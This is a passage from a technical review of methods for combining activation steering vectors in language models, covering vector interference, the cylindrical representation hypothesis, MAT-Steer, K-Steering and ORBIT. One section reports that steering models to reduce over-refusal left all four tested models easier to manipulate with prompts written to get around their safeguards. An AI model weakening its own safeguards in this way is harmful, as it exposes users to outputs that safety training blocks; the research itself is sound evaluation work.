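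How much this matters depends on the length of the activation. Suppose the activation has length 20 and is at right angles to all four vectors. Adding one vector at a strength of 4 turns it by 11 degrees and gives that concept an angular concept score of 0.20. Adding all four at that strength turns it by 22 degrees and gives each concept a score of 0.19. Each concept's score barely falls, but the activation turns twice as far from its usual direction. Strengths that are just low enough for single vectors can therefore be too high when the vectors are added together.

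If the vectors do not have length 1, αₖ in both formulas becomes the strength times the length. Suppose a user adds two vectors of lengths 10 and 2, each at a strength of 1, and their cosine is −0.5. The total push along the shorter vector is 2 + 10 × (−0.5) = −3, which is away from the concept that the user added it to promote.

### Why orthogonal vectors can still interfere

The formulas describe the activation immediately after the edit, but later layers can make the concepts interact even if their vectors are at right angles.

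Let x and y be the amounts of two concepts in the activation, both initially 0, and suppose a unit in a later layer computes max(0, x + y − 5). Adding the steering vector for either concept at strength 4 leaves the unit at 0. Adding both at that strength raises it to 3, so the model does something that neither vector caused alone.

A later layer can also make perpendicular vectors almost parallel. If it turns (x, y) into (3x + 3y, 0.2y), the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (3, 0) and (3, 0.2). A cosine of zero at the edited layer is therefore a poor measure of how much the concepts overlap in the rest of the model.

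Behaviours can also share computation for more ordinary reasons. Being brief and giving examples both affect when the model ends its answer, so steering towards both sends conflicting signals to whatever part of the model controls this.

Measuring interference properly takes four runs: one without steering, one with each vector alone, and one with both. The interference on concept j is its score with both vectors minus its score with vⱼ alone. Suppose brevity scores 0.2 without steering, 0.7 with a brevity vector, and 0.5 when a German vector is added to the brevity vector, so the interference is −0.2. If the German vector alone lowers brevity from 0.2 to 0, its side effect is large enough to account for the whole loss. If it leaves brevity at 0.2, the loss comes from an interaction between the two vectors.

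### Is overlap unavoidable?

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that concepts have to overlap. A space with d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so a model with more independent concepts than dimensions cannot make them all perpendicular. Their example puts three independent concepts into a two-dimensional plane.

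The argument is correct, but it covers only exact right angles, and a plane is an extreme case. Three directions in a plane overlap least when the cosine between each pair has a magnitude of 0.5. If they are 120 degrees apart, each cosine is −0.5, and adding all three vectors at a strength of 4 gives each concept a net push of 4 − 2 − 2 = 0.

Spaces with thousands of dimensions have far more room. For two random directions in d dimensions, a standard bound is:

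P(|cos| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/2)

For a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, this guarantees room for about 28,000 directions whose pairwise cosines are all between −0.1 and 0.1. Raising the limit to 0.2 makes room for more than 10¹⁷. Storing more concepts than dimensions in this way is called superposition, which Gao and colleagues mention only as related work.

When two steering vectors are each added at strength 4, a cosine of 0.1 or −0.1 between them changes the push along each concept from 4 to 4.4 or 3.6. The counting argument therefore rules out perfectly independent control, but it does not show that interference has to be large. Still, ten other vectors at the same strength, each with a cosine of −0.1 to the first, would cancel its push completely. The directions for a model's concepts are also not random, so related concepts such as joy and humour may overlap much more than the bound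 suggests.

### The cylindrical account

In their hypothesis, Gao and colleagues keep the idea that each concept is a direction but drop the requirement that independent concepts be orthogonal. For a given prompt, the axis of the cylinder is the difference between an activation that leads to fluent text with the target concept and the prompt's current activation. Several concepts contribute to this axis.

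Suppose the axis is (2, 0), the sum of (1, 1) from the target concept and (1, −1) from another concept. Both contribute equally along the axis, and their perpendicular components cancel. An ordinary steering vector is derived from many prompts, so it usually won't align exactly with the axis for any one prompt. The vector (1, 0.5) leans towards the target concept, and (1, −0.5) leans towards the other. Both have a cosine of 0.89 with the axis, but the hypothesis predicts that the first will bring out the target concept sooner.

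In the full version, a plane at right angles to the axis summarises the most important sideways movement. Gao and colleagues call the parts of this plane that favour the target concept sensitive sectors. They argue that the axis is not enough to locate these sectors, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis. In the example, if the target contributed (1, −1) and the other concept (1, 1), the axis would still be (2, 0), but the opposite side would favour the target.

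They tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts, mainly in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama 2 7B Chat. For single prompts, they optimised steering vectors of many lengths, used the main direction among them as the axis, and measured how well the model produced the target text at points around it. The good and bad sides stayed in roughly the same places along the axis. This fits the hypothesis, but almost any smoothly changing score has a better and a worse side near a given line, whether or not concepts overlap.

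In another test, they gradually removed the part of an ordinary steering vector perpendicular to the axis. It then took higher strengths both to make the concept appear and to make the text break down. But their formula also shortens the vector. If a vector of length 10 has a cosine of 0.3 with the axis, removing the perpendicular part leaves a length of 3. A shorter vector would probably need higher strengths for both effects whatever its direction, so a fairer test would restore the original length.

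Gao and colleagues also compared prompts with similar axes. If the axis determined the sensitive sectors, these prompts should respond at similar strengths, but the correlation was −0.034 and not statistically significant. The cylindrical hypothesis predicts this lack of correlation, but a lot of noise in the strength at which a judge first detects the concept would also produce it. The experiments are therefore compatible with the hypothesis but give little reason to prefer it to simpler ones.

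A second steering vector mostly moves activations perpendicular to the first concept's axis, so it should strengthen the first concept's steering on some prompts and weaken it on others, even though the cosine between the two vectors never changes. The experiments steered one concept at a time, so this prediction is untested.

### What a single vector changes besides its target

Some of what looks like interference may be present before a second vector is added. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied this with over-refusal, the tendency of safety-trained models to decline harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They steered four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to reduce it, then tested whether anything else had changed. They call this specificity and distinguish three kinds:

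- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities, such as mathematics, stay the same.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays the same. The model should still refuse requests that really are harmful.
- Robust specificity means that the related behaviour also holds on unfamiliar inputs, including ones designed to defeat it.

Most of the five steering methods made the models more willing to answer harmless requests. The models usually kept their general abilities and continued to refuse plainly harmful requests. But all four models became easier to manipulate with prompts written to get around their safeguards, even when the examples used for steering included harmful requests paired with refusals. A developer who checked only general abilities and refusals of plainly harmful requests would have concluded that the steering was safe.

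The same pattern appeared in a task that does not involve refusals. Goyal and Daumé steered the models to trust a passage in the prompt over what they had learned in training. They again measured general specificity with standard benchmarks. They measured control specificity by asking questions with no passage, and robust specificity by adding a distracting passage on a related subject. For example, when the question was who won the 1994 college basketball championship, the distracting passage named the 1996 winner.

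The table gives the share of correct answers before and after steering with a difference-of-means vector. In the first column, the correct answer is the one in the passage.

| Model | Passage with new answer | No passage | Distracting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 → 0.52 | 0.49 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.55 → 0.80 | 0.42 → 0.40 | 0.25 → 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.52 → 0.62 | 0.32 → 0.27 | 0.22 → 0.04 |
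| Gemma 2 2B | 0.55 → 0.69 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.01 |

The steering worked and barely affected questions without a passage. But with a distracting passage, accuracy fell by almost half in the larger Llama model and nearly to zero in the other three. This is probably because the examples used to make the vector never contrasted a relevant passage with an irrelevant one. The vector seems to represent using the passage whether or not it answers the question.

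Each vector in a sum can cause side effects like these. An experiment that scores only the target concepts will not detect them, and most experiments on addition score only those concepts and either text quality or general prediction.

### Five behaviours in one vector

An early attempt to combine vectors went badly. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, 2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat on multiple-choice questions about five behaviours: myopia (preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later), wealth-seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration, and political sycophancy. Each vector came from 500 questions, and the score was the share of answers that matched the behaviour.

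They first found a good strength for each vector alone. All the behaviours except sycophancy responded, by varying amounts. They then merged the five vectors into one in eight ways, based on three choices: whether to sum or average the vectors, whether to weight each by its own best strength or weight them all equally, and whether to add or subtract the result.

Only myopia still showed a substantial effect in the right direction, and even that was unreliable. One weighted sum increased myopia more than the myopia vector did alone, but subtracting the corresponding sum also increased it. No combination kept a substantial effect on wealth-seeking. Adding the merged vector generally lowered the score for opposition to immigration and subtracting it raised the score, the reverse of the intended effect. In some cases the model gave nearly the same answer to every question.

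The algebra suggests possible reasons. The search had selected the strength with the largest effect that did not produce too many invalid or identical answers. At such strengths, the sum of five orthogonal edits of equal size is about 2.2 times as long as each edit. Averaging the edits avoids this but reduces each one to a fifth of its strength.

van der Weij and colleagues also left the vectors at their original lengths, so a long vector could have overwhelmed a short one or even reversed its effect, as in the example with lengths 10 and 2. That might explain the result for immigration. It remains a guess, because they did not report the cosines between the vectors.

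Adding the vectors at five neighbouring layers, from myopia at layer 11 to opposition to immigration at layer 15, with one shared coefficient improved the results. The myopia and wealth-seeking vectors then worked about as well as they had individually. The effects on agreeableness and opposition to immigration were smaller and unstable, and agreeableness moved the wrong way at low strengths. Accuracy at predicting the next token of ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points at coefficients of 1 and −1.

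They concluded that vectors interact less harmfully when added at different layers than when merged at one layer. However, they tried 81 values of the shared coefficient, from −2 to 2, for the separate layers and only a few fixed strengths for the merged vectors. By layer 15, the residual stream contains all five vectors either way, unless the layers in between have changed them. The finer search may have mattered as much as the separate layers.

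### Three vectors and the gain that remains

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, report much smaller losses. They steered Gemma-2-2B-it at layer 10 towards refusing harmful requests, avoiding stereotypes and answering truthfully, with 200 prompts for each. They built vectors by activation addition and by contrastive activation addition, and summed the three vectors for the combined test. Their own method combines selected features of a sparse autoencoder rather than simply adding vectors.

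| Measure | Unsteered | Activation addition: alone → combined | Contrastive activation addition: alone → combined | Sparse features: alone → combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 0.940 | 0.985 → 0.955 | 0.990 → 0.960 | 1.000 → 0.980 |
| Fairness | 0.825 | 0.954 → 0.859 | 0.958 → 0.897 | 0.965 → 0.944 |
| Truthfulness | 0.867 | 0.940 → 0.908 | 0.947 → 0.907 | 0.973 → 0.933 |

The unsteered model already refused 94% of the requests. Steering for refusal alone raised the rate to 98.5–100%, and combined steering raised it to 95.5–98.0%. With activation addition, steering for refusal alone added 4.5 percentage points and combined steering added only 1.5, so two thirds of the gain disappeared. With 200 prompts, 1.5 points is three extra refusals, too few to be sure that combined steering with this method had any effect.

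Fairness had more room to improve, so its results are clearer. The sum kept about a quarter of the gain with activation addition and just over half with the contrastive version. Across all three measures, plain sums kept 26% to 56% of the gain, while the sparse method kept 62% to 85%.

The text also became slightly less grammatical. With contrastive activation addition, grammatical errors averaged 0.87 per hundred tokens without steering, 1.18 with one vector and 1.40 with three. We would expect more errors from a longer edit. But He and colleagues do not report the cosines between the vectors or say whether they retuned the strength for the sum, so we can't tell how many of the added errors better tuning would prevent.

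### Language and conciseness

The best evidence that plain addition can work comes from *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026). Its survey of earlier work includes a small success by Stolfo and colleagues, who combined two instructions by steering at separate layers, though with one model and few prompts. Kang and colleagues suspected that many failures came from unsuitable layers and strengths.

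One experiment steered four Llama and Qwen models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, to answer English questions briefly and in another language. The vector for a language was the difference between average activations on texts in that language and average activations on English texts. The vector for conciseness came from comparing prompts with and without a request such as "Be concise". Both vectors were scaled to length 1.

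Each vector was then tested alone at four layers and five strengths. Steering worked best at an early layer for language and usually nearer the middle for conciseness. The settings chosen for Llama-3.1-8B were a strength of 4 at layer 6 for language and 6 at layer 14 for conciseness. For Qwen2.5-14B, the strengths were 40 and 60, respectively. In the combined test, each vector was added at its own layer with these settings.

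The models could produce short answers in the target language, but results varied a lot between languages. Qwen2.5-14B did best and Llama-3.1-8B worst. In all four models, steering generally scored lower on average than a prompt asking for a brief answer in that language.

Kang and colleagues' standard for success could be low. One answer they list as a success came from Llama-3.1-8B, which was asked in English how vaccinations work and what herd immunity is. It replied in ungrammatical German that vaccines protect against infections, and that no infection means no illness and no pain. The answer is short and in German, but it leaves out herd immunity.

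The overall score was the harmonic mean of three numbers: the share of answers in the right language, a judge's rating of relevance and coherence, and the reduction in length. For an answer of L tokens, against a baseline of L₀:

conciseness = 1 − min(L/L₀, 1)

This formula may create some apparent interference. If the baseline answer is in English and another language needs 1.5 times as many tokens for the same content, an answer in that language with half the content scores 0.25 instead of 0.5. Steering the language would then lower the conciseness score without changing the amount of content in the answer.

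### Does orthogonality explain the result?

The cosine similarity between the language and conciseness vectors was close to zero in most layers and slightly positive in later ones. Kang and colleagues suggest that this overlap explains why the pair gave mixed results. For comparison, they combined the language vector with one that affects refusals, which was more consistently orthogonal to it. That pair beat the prompting baseline on average in all four models.

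The comparison is weaker than it looks because the models often refused the baseline prompts, so those prompts were easier to outperform than a simple request for a short answer in German.

A small positive cosine is also an unlikely cause of weak steering. With the strengths used in Llama-3.1-8B, a cosine of 0.1 would raise the push for language from 4 to 4.6 and the push for conciseness from 6 to 6.4. The researchers also found the overlap in late layers, but they edited early and middle ones. They compared vectors from the same depth, whereas the two vectors they added were at different depths.

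Kang and colleagues also found that in individual languages where adding a second vector substantially reduced success, the cosine between the two vectors tended to be further from zero, though not always. They call this preliminary support for the idea that vectors need to be orthogonal, which seems right. Near-orthogonality probably helps because it removes the conflict that the push formula describes, but it can't be sufficient, given what later layers can do to orthogonal vectors.

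### What separates the failures from the successes

The studies differ in almost every setting that could matter.

| | van der Weij and colleagues | He and colleagues, plain sums | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors combined | 5 | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Where they add them | One layer, or five neighbouring layers | One layer | A layer chosen for each vector |
| Scaling | Original lengths | Not stated | Length 1 |
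| Cosines | Not reported | Not reported | Mostly near zero |
| Result | Mostly failed at one layer, two behaviours worked at five | About a quarter to just over half of the gain kept | Worked, but language with conciseness was usually worse than prompting |

Scaling is probably one important difference. Kang and colleagues found that the original length of the language vectors grew sharply with depth, while the conciseness vectors stayed fairly short. Without rescaling, the sum of the two at a late layer would therefore have been mostly the language vector. The same problem may have affected the wealth-seeking and immigration vectors.

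The number of vectors also matters, since the sum of five orthogonal vectors of equal length is about 1.6 times as long as the sum of two. The kind of concept may matter too. Language and length are fairly separate properties of an answer, whereas many of the questions on wealth-seeking and myopia concern money. The tests of all five behaviours also relied on a choice between two answer tokens, so their vectors could easily have shared a preference for one of those tokens.

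The evidence for adding vectors at separate layers is weaker than the results suggest. In a test with three attributes, Kang and colleagues added two of the vectors at the same layer, and steering still beat their prompting baseline in every model. They did not compare using one layer with using several for the same pair of concepts. Each vector may simply need a layer where it works, and two vectors may be able to share that layer if they are nearly orthogonal and the total edit is not too large.

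The push formula can be used to test whether a combination fails because its vectors overlap. If overlap is the cause, correcting the strengths for the vectors' cosines should restore both effects, as long as the longer edit does not damage the text. If both concepts already receive the intended push and the combination still fails, the more likely cause is the total length of the edit or an interaction in later layers. Lowering all the strengths together would help distinguish these two causes, since an edit that is only too long should work at some lower strength.

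## Methods for steering several concepts together

A sum of steering vectors can fail because the vectors overlap, a long vector overwhelms a short one, or the whole edit is too large. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the directions of the vectors, the tokens or layers they act on, or the form of the edit. These methods need to be evaluated on each concept separately, because an average score can hide a concept that did not improve.

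### Measuring joint control

Suppose steering towards two concepts raises the first score by 6 points and lowers the second by 1. The average gain is 2.5 points, the same as if the scores had risen by 4 and 1. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, report three measures that tell these cases apart. With Δₖ for the change in the score of concept k:

- The minimum improvement is the smallest Δₖ.
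- The fraction improved is the share of target concepts with a positive Δₖ, averaged over the answers.
- The geometric gain is the geometric mean of the changes, with a minus sign unless every concept improved.

Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents taking the logarithm of zero, the last measure is:

geometric gain = ±(|Δ₁| × … × |Δ_K|)^(1/K)

The geometric gain is −2.4 for the changes of 6 and −1, and 2 for the changes of 4 and 1. Negative values are hard to interpret. If the first concept had gained 10 points instead of 6, the geometric gain would have fallen to −3.2, even though one concept did better and the other did no worse. The minimum improvement doesn't have this problem. None of the three measures accounts for text quality, so they still need to be reported with a coherence score.

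### Changing the directions

The simplest way to stop two vectors overlapping is to subtract the overlap from one of them. Suppose the unit vectors for warmth and sycophancy are u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. Subtracting the overlap from the warmth vector gives:

u₁′ = u₁ − 0.6u₂ = (0.64, −0.48)

The new vector is at right angles to u₂, so adding it leaves the activation's component along sycophancy unchanged. Its length is only 0.8. A higher strength can make up for the shorter length, but it can't restore what the subtraction removed. Removing the overlap improves the warmth vector if the overlap represents agreeing with the user, but it loses some of the concept if the overlap represents gentle phrasing, which is part of warmth. The loss grows with the cosine, and at a cosine of 0.87, less than half of the vector's length remains.

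Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, keep both vectors whole and change the coordinates instead. They write the activation as an amount of each vector plus a remainder r at right angles to both:

h = r + z₁u₁ + z₂u₂

Their method has four steps:

1. For each vector, find the range of strengths over which the concept score rises steadily, and relabel its ends as −1 and 1.
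2. Solve for the amounts z₁ and z₂ in the current activation.
3. Replace them with the amounts that match the requested levels.
4. Add the parts together again, leaving r as it was.

The first step matters even for a single vector. The score for power-seeking flattened below a strength of about −0.6 and peaked at about 0.5, so those strengths were rescaled to −1 and 1.

A user could also set the concepts one at a time without the new coordinates. They would move the activation along u₁ until its component along u₁ reaches the target, then do the same with u₂. The result depends on which concept is set first. In the table, the activation starts at (0, 0), and the targets are 1 for warmth and −1 for sycophancy.

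| Method | Result | Component along warmth | Component along sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set warmth, then sycophancy | (0.04, −1.28) | 0.04 | −1 |
| Set sycophancy, then warmth | (1, −0.8) | 1 | −0.04 |
| Set both amounts in the new coordinates | (0.4, −0.8) | 0.4 | −0.4 |

When the user sets the concepts one at a time, the second step almost completely undoes the first. With the new coordinates, the order no longer matters, but the two vectors still partly cancel. To get components of exactly 1 and −1, the user would have to move to (1, −2), which is 2.5 times as far from the start as (0.4, −0.8).

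Plain addition at strengths of 1 and −1 gives the same result as the last row. Under the method's formulas, adding δ to the amount z₁ adds δu₁ to the activation, so a change of coordinates alone cannot improve plain addition. The benefit comes from setting the amounts instead of adding to them. If an activation contains 0.5 units of warmth and 2 of sycophancy, adding 1 and −1 gives 1.5 and 1, whereas setting the amounts gives 1 and −1.

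The main tests used multiple-choice questions and Llama 2 7B Chat. Ogasawara and colleagues measured interference as the average standard deviation of one concept's score when they changed the strength of another. For five pairs of concepts with cosines between 0.62 and 0.87, interference was 1.51 with plain addition and 0.83 with the new coordinates. When they set the concepts one after the other, it was 0.98 for the first and 0.36 for the second, an average of 0.67. The new coordinates therefore made the result independent of order but did not reduce interference more than setting the concepts in turn.

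They also measured how far steering could move one concept's score while holding the other at a fixed strength. With the other concept at −1, the range was 1.55 for plain addition and 3.22 for both methods of setting the amounts. With the other concept at 1, it was 1.79 for plain addition, 3.04 for setting the amounts in turn and 3.51 for the new coordinates. Most of the improvement therefore came from setting the amounts. The advantage disappeared for myopia when the other concept was wealth-seeking, whose vector is almost at right angles to myopia's. With wealth-seeking at −1, myopia's range was 2.0 for plain addition and 1.3 for the new coordinates.

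A test on three datasets for truthfulness, toxicity and bias gave similar results. In Llama 3.1 8B, setting the amounts raised the share of truthful choices from 63% to 84% without the new coordinates and to 78.5% with them. Plain addition lowered the share to 54% with the rescaled range and to 43.5% without it.

Warmth and sycophancy were harder to separate. Without steering, the model preferred the sycophantic answer 85% of the time and the warm answer 61.5% of the time. Plain addition, aimed at more warmth and less sycophancy, lowered sycophancy to 51.5% but also lowered warmth to 30%. The new coordinates gave 51.5% for sycophancy and 43% for warmth, which was still well below its unsteered level. Ogasawara and colleagues suggest that the training examples are partly responsible, since few were warm without being sycophantic. They also report 42% for addition in the new coordinates. At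 equal strengths, addition in the new coordinates should be identical to plain addition, so some other setting probably differed.

### Choosing which tokens each vector affects

Two vectors conflict most directly when they act on the same token. In MAT-Steer, each concept therefore has a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly its vector acts on each token. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, developed the method. (They are a different group from those behind TopoSteer and COAST.) The edit is:

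Gₖ(h) = σ(wₖ · h + bₖ)

h′ = h + Σ Gₖ(h)θₖ

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and θₖ is the steering vector for concept k. The method then rescales h′ to the original length of h. Training learns wₖ, bₖ and θₖ for all concepts together and leaves the model's weights alone. The training loss has four parts:

- It compares edited activations from bad examples with activations from good ones. The comparison covers the whole distributions, so it can detect differences in spread as well as in the average.
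- It penalises open gates on good examples, which need no correction.
- A sparsity penalty on bad examples encourages most gates to stay near zero.
- An orthogonality penalty discourages overlap by adding up the squared cosines between the vectors.

Suppose the unit vectors for two concepts have a cosine of −0.5. If both gates are 1, the combined steering vector has a component of 0.5 along each concept's vector. If the gates are 0.9 and 0.1, the components are 0.85 for the first concept and −0.35 for the second. Gating therefore helps only if the second concept doesn't matter much at that token.

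MAT-Steer raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on TruthfulQA, from 48.1% to 57.6% on Toxigen (toxic language), and from 51.8% to 60.3% on BBQ (social bias). On all three, it outperformed the other steering methods and the fine-tuned models in the comparison. But the comparison did not include a sum of separately built steering vectors, so it doesn't show how much MAT-Steer improves on plain addition.

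The gates mostly worked as intended. On 100 toxic texts, the toxicity gate averaged 0.61 and the gates for other concepts averaged 0.14. On 100 neutral texts, the toxicity gate averaged 0.08 and the others 0.12.

Nguyen and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 4.6 points without the penalty on good examples, 3.9 without the sparsity penalty, 2.3 without the orthogonality penalty and 2.1 without the rescaling. Because this test measures only truthfulness, it cannot show whether the orthogonality penalty reduced interference among truthfulness, toxicity and bias. A comparison of rules for choosing tokens is hard to use because its unsteered scores match those reported elsewhere for Qwen2.5-7B, while its MAT-Steer scores match those for Llama.

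GPT-4o scored longer answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the answer with the higher average won. MAT-Steer won 55.8% of comparisons with the best rival steering method. Averaging the five scores can hide a loss of coherence. It also favors longer answers, because more verbose text gets a higher verbosity score.

Dynamic Activation Composition, which Scalena and colleagues proposed in 2024, adjusts each vector's strength during generation according to how much the vector changes the model's next-token probabilities. For example, a vector that steers an answer towards German makes a large difference at the first word, but once the answer is in German, the model would probably continue in German without it. The measured change is then small, so the method lowers the vector's strength, which reduces interference with other vectors. Rules for steering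 a single concept usually set the strength from the activation instead. Measuring the change in the output takes extra computation because the model has to run with and without the vector.

### Using different layers or positions

Another option is to steer each concept at its own layer, but the experiments by van der Weij and colleagues and by Kang and colleagues did not isolate the effect of using separate layers. A direct test would steer the same two concepts at one shared layer and at two separate layers, with the best strengths found for each setup.

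When several concepts are steered at the same layer, the choice of layer is likely to matter because it determines both how much their vectors overlap and the vectors' relative lengths. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the cosine between the vectors for two tones of voice can change from near zero to strongly negative with depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, the longest of their personality vectors was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 but only 1.4 times as long at layer 14, and which vector was longest also varied by layer.

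The layer where steering expresses the concepts most strongly may also make the text less coherent. One experiment added vectors for humour and sycophancy to Llama-3.1-8B, and the average concept score ranged from 0.7 to 6.1 out of 10 depending on the layer. The highest score came at layer 16, where coherence fell to 50 out of 100. The experiment used a fixed steering strength, so a lower strength at that layer might have done better.

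Using separate token positions could work in a similar way, with one vector applied to the last token of the prompt and another to the first word of the answer. Prefix Steering shows that such short edits can have lasting effects, but Zhu and Zhu steered one concept at a time. They also compared steering with adding prompt tokens, and found that the match in attention outputs generally became less accurate with more prompt tokens or more steered tokens. A request for two behaviours usually takes more words than a request for one, so a short edit may imitate it less well.

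### Following a classifier's gradient

K-Steering doesn't use a fixed vector for each concept. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, train a small neural network to recognise all the concepts from an activation. To steer, they compute which change in the activation would raise the network's scores for the target concepts:

L = average logit of concepts to avoid − average logit of target concepts

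h ← h − α∇L

The gradient ∇L points in the direction that increases L fastest, so subtracting it lowers L. The user can take one step or several smaller ones.

Because the network is nonlinear, the direction of the edit can depend on the activation. Suppose the logit for a single target concept is −(x − 3)², which is highest at x = 3. With α = 0.25, one step moves x from 1 to 2, leaves it at 3, and moves it from 5 to 4. A fixed vector that helped at x = 1 would push in the wrong direction at x = 5.

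However, the averages in L allow one concept to dominate. If both target logits start at 2 and a step changes them to 8 and 0, their average rises from 2 to 4, so the loss improves even though the second concept is weaker.

Oozeer and colleagues tested up to three concepts at a time in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For each combination, they searched for the highest strength at which a judge model still rated the text coherent, and they did the same for the baseline, an average of difference-of-means vectors. A higher strength can make up for dividing by the number of vectors, so averaging itself does not put the baseline at a disadvantage. But one shared strength cannot correct an imbalance between a long vector and a short one.

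K-Steering did better than the averaged vectors in every model and for every number of concepts tested. The main score came from a second classifier, trained on separate examples, which read activations at the final layer. This probably favours K-Steering, because the method optimises a classifier with the same design. As a check, the researchers used a language model to compare the answers for the combinations where the two methods differed most. Its verdict matched the classifier's in 10 of 15 cases, which is modest support given that these were the clearest differences.

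### Rotating in a shared subspace

ORBIT extends Angular Steering, which rotates activations within a plane for one concept, to several concepts. Ghasemi and colleagues first build a plane for each concept. Its main axis bₖ is the difference of means, scaled to length 1. They then combine the planes into one subspace with perpendicular axes. This leaves the concepts' main axes at whatever angles they had. The edit has four steps for each token the model generates:

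1. Measure the component sₖ = h · bₖ along each concept's main axis.
2. Set a gate gₖ = max(0, −sₖ), which is above zero only if the activation points away from the concept.
3. Add up the main axes, each multiplied by its gate, and scale the sum to length 1. This is the target direction t.
4. Turn the part of the activation inside the subspace, h_in, to point along t.

The result is:

h′ = h − h_in + ‖h_in‖t

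Suppose two concepts have perpendicular main axes and an activation has components of −3 and −4 along them. The gates are 3 and 4, so t = (0.6, 0.8) and the new components are 3 and 4. The activation now points towards both concepts, and its length is unchanged.

If the components are −3 and 4, only the first gate opens, so the target lies entirely along the first axis and the rotation turns (−3, 4) into (5, 0). This removes the second component, even though the activation already pointed towards that concept. The gates set the mixture of concepts in the target, not the size of the rotation, so even (−0.01, 4) becomes (4, 0), while (0.01, 4) stays the same. This abrupt change could make the method sensitive to small differences between tokens. The effect on the text may be milder than the example suggests, because ORBIT edits the normalised copy of the stream that each block reads, not the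 stream itself.

ORBIT also has an optional boost, which adds a difference-of-means vector for each concept whose gate is open. The boost makes the effect stronger, but it brings back a strength parameter to tune, and the edit no longer preserves length.

The main tests covered every set of one, two or three concepts drawn from five tones of voice, and from five personality traits such as deception, empathy and humour. A judge model scored each concept from 0 to 10. The table gives the results for three concepts at once. "Sum" means a plain sum of difference-of-means vectors.

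| Model | Concepts | Score: unsteered | Score: sum | Score: ORBIT | Geometric gain: sum | Geometric gain: ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Tones | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.79 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Tones | 5.21 | 5.62 | 5.59 | −0.02 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tones | 5.16 | 5.74 | 5.65 | −0.07 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Traits | 1.92 | 2.33 | 3.75 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Traits | 1.79 | 1.84 | 3.18 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
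| Llama-3.1-8B | Traits | 1.86 | 2.21 | 3.83 | 0.99 | 1.22 |

ORBIT clearly outperformed the plain sum on traits. On tones, the plain sum had a slightly higher average score in two of the three models, but ORBIT had a better geometric gain in all three. Coherence was similar for both methods, at 84 to 90 out of 100, compared with 90 to 94 without steering.

The positive geometric gains do not mean that all the target concepts improved together, although Ghasemi and colleagues take them as confirmation of this. For three tones in Llama-3.2-3B, the geometric gain was just above zero, but the minimum improvement was −0.99 and only 48% of target concepts improved. The plain sum had the same minimum improvement. The figures for the fraction improved need some care, because the paper gives ORBIT's result for two traits in the same model as 57% in the text and 81% in the full results.

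To test whether the shared subspace matters, they also combined separate rotations for empathy and sycophancy in simpler ways, such as adding the changes or applying one rotation after the other. The sycophancy score was 1.9 without steering, at most 2.0 with these combinations, and 3.4 with ORBIT. They do not state whether ORBIT used its boost here, so the boost may account for some of the difference. The shared subspace added little for conciseness and expertise, two opposed concepts whose vectors have a cosine of −0.45 at layer 14. ORBIT averaged 7.03 on this pair, compared with 6.91 for the best simpler combination and 6.63 without steering.

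The boost also has a limited safe range. Across pairs of traits in Qwen, doubling the boost multiplier from 1 to 2 raised the average concept score from 3.5 to 4.1 but lowered coherence from 82 to 57. But for humour and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, coherence stayed at 89 or above even at four times the calibrated boost. A boost that is safe for one combination of concepts and model may be too strong for another.

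### How far the comparisons can be trusted

The studies differ in how fairly they treat plain addition and in what they measure.

| Method | Concepts at once | Model sizes | Plain addition | Text quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting amounts | 2 or 3 | 7 to 8 billion | Strength range rescaled for each vector | Main tests are multiple-choice |
| MAT-Steer | 3 on questions, up to 5 in writing | 7 to 8 billion | Not among the baselines | Coherence is part of an average |
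| K-Steering | 1 to 3 | 3 to 7 billion | One strength and layer tuned for each comparison | Coherence limits the strength |
| ORBIT | 1 to 5 | 3 to 8 billion | Strength and layer tuned, but one layer only | Separate coherence score |

ORBIT rotates the input to every block in every layer, while the plain sum it is compared with is added at only one layer. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of rotating from the benefit of editing more layers. Ghasemi and colleagues argue that rotation has the advantage that it can be applied at every layer, whereas repeated additions build up. They may be right, but a small addition at several layers would be a better baseline.

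Tests of rival methods are also hard to interpret. Ghasemi and colleagues found that K-Steering barely affected most combinations of traits. But they trained a classifier with 128 units per hidden layer for 5 passes through the data, while Oozeer and colleagues had used 256 units and 30 passes.

They also steered Llama-3-8B towards helpful, coherent and concise answers. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and lower verbosity is better.

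| Method | Helpfulness | Coherence | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 3.47 | 3.68 | 2.71 |
| MAT-Steer | 3.23 | 3.46 | 2.89 |
| ORBIT | 3.47 | 3.76 | 2.50 |

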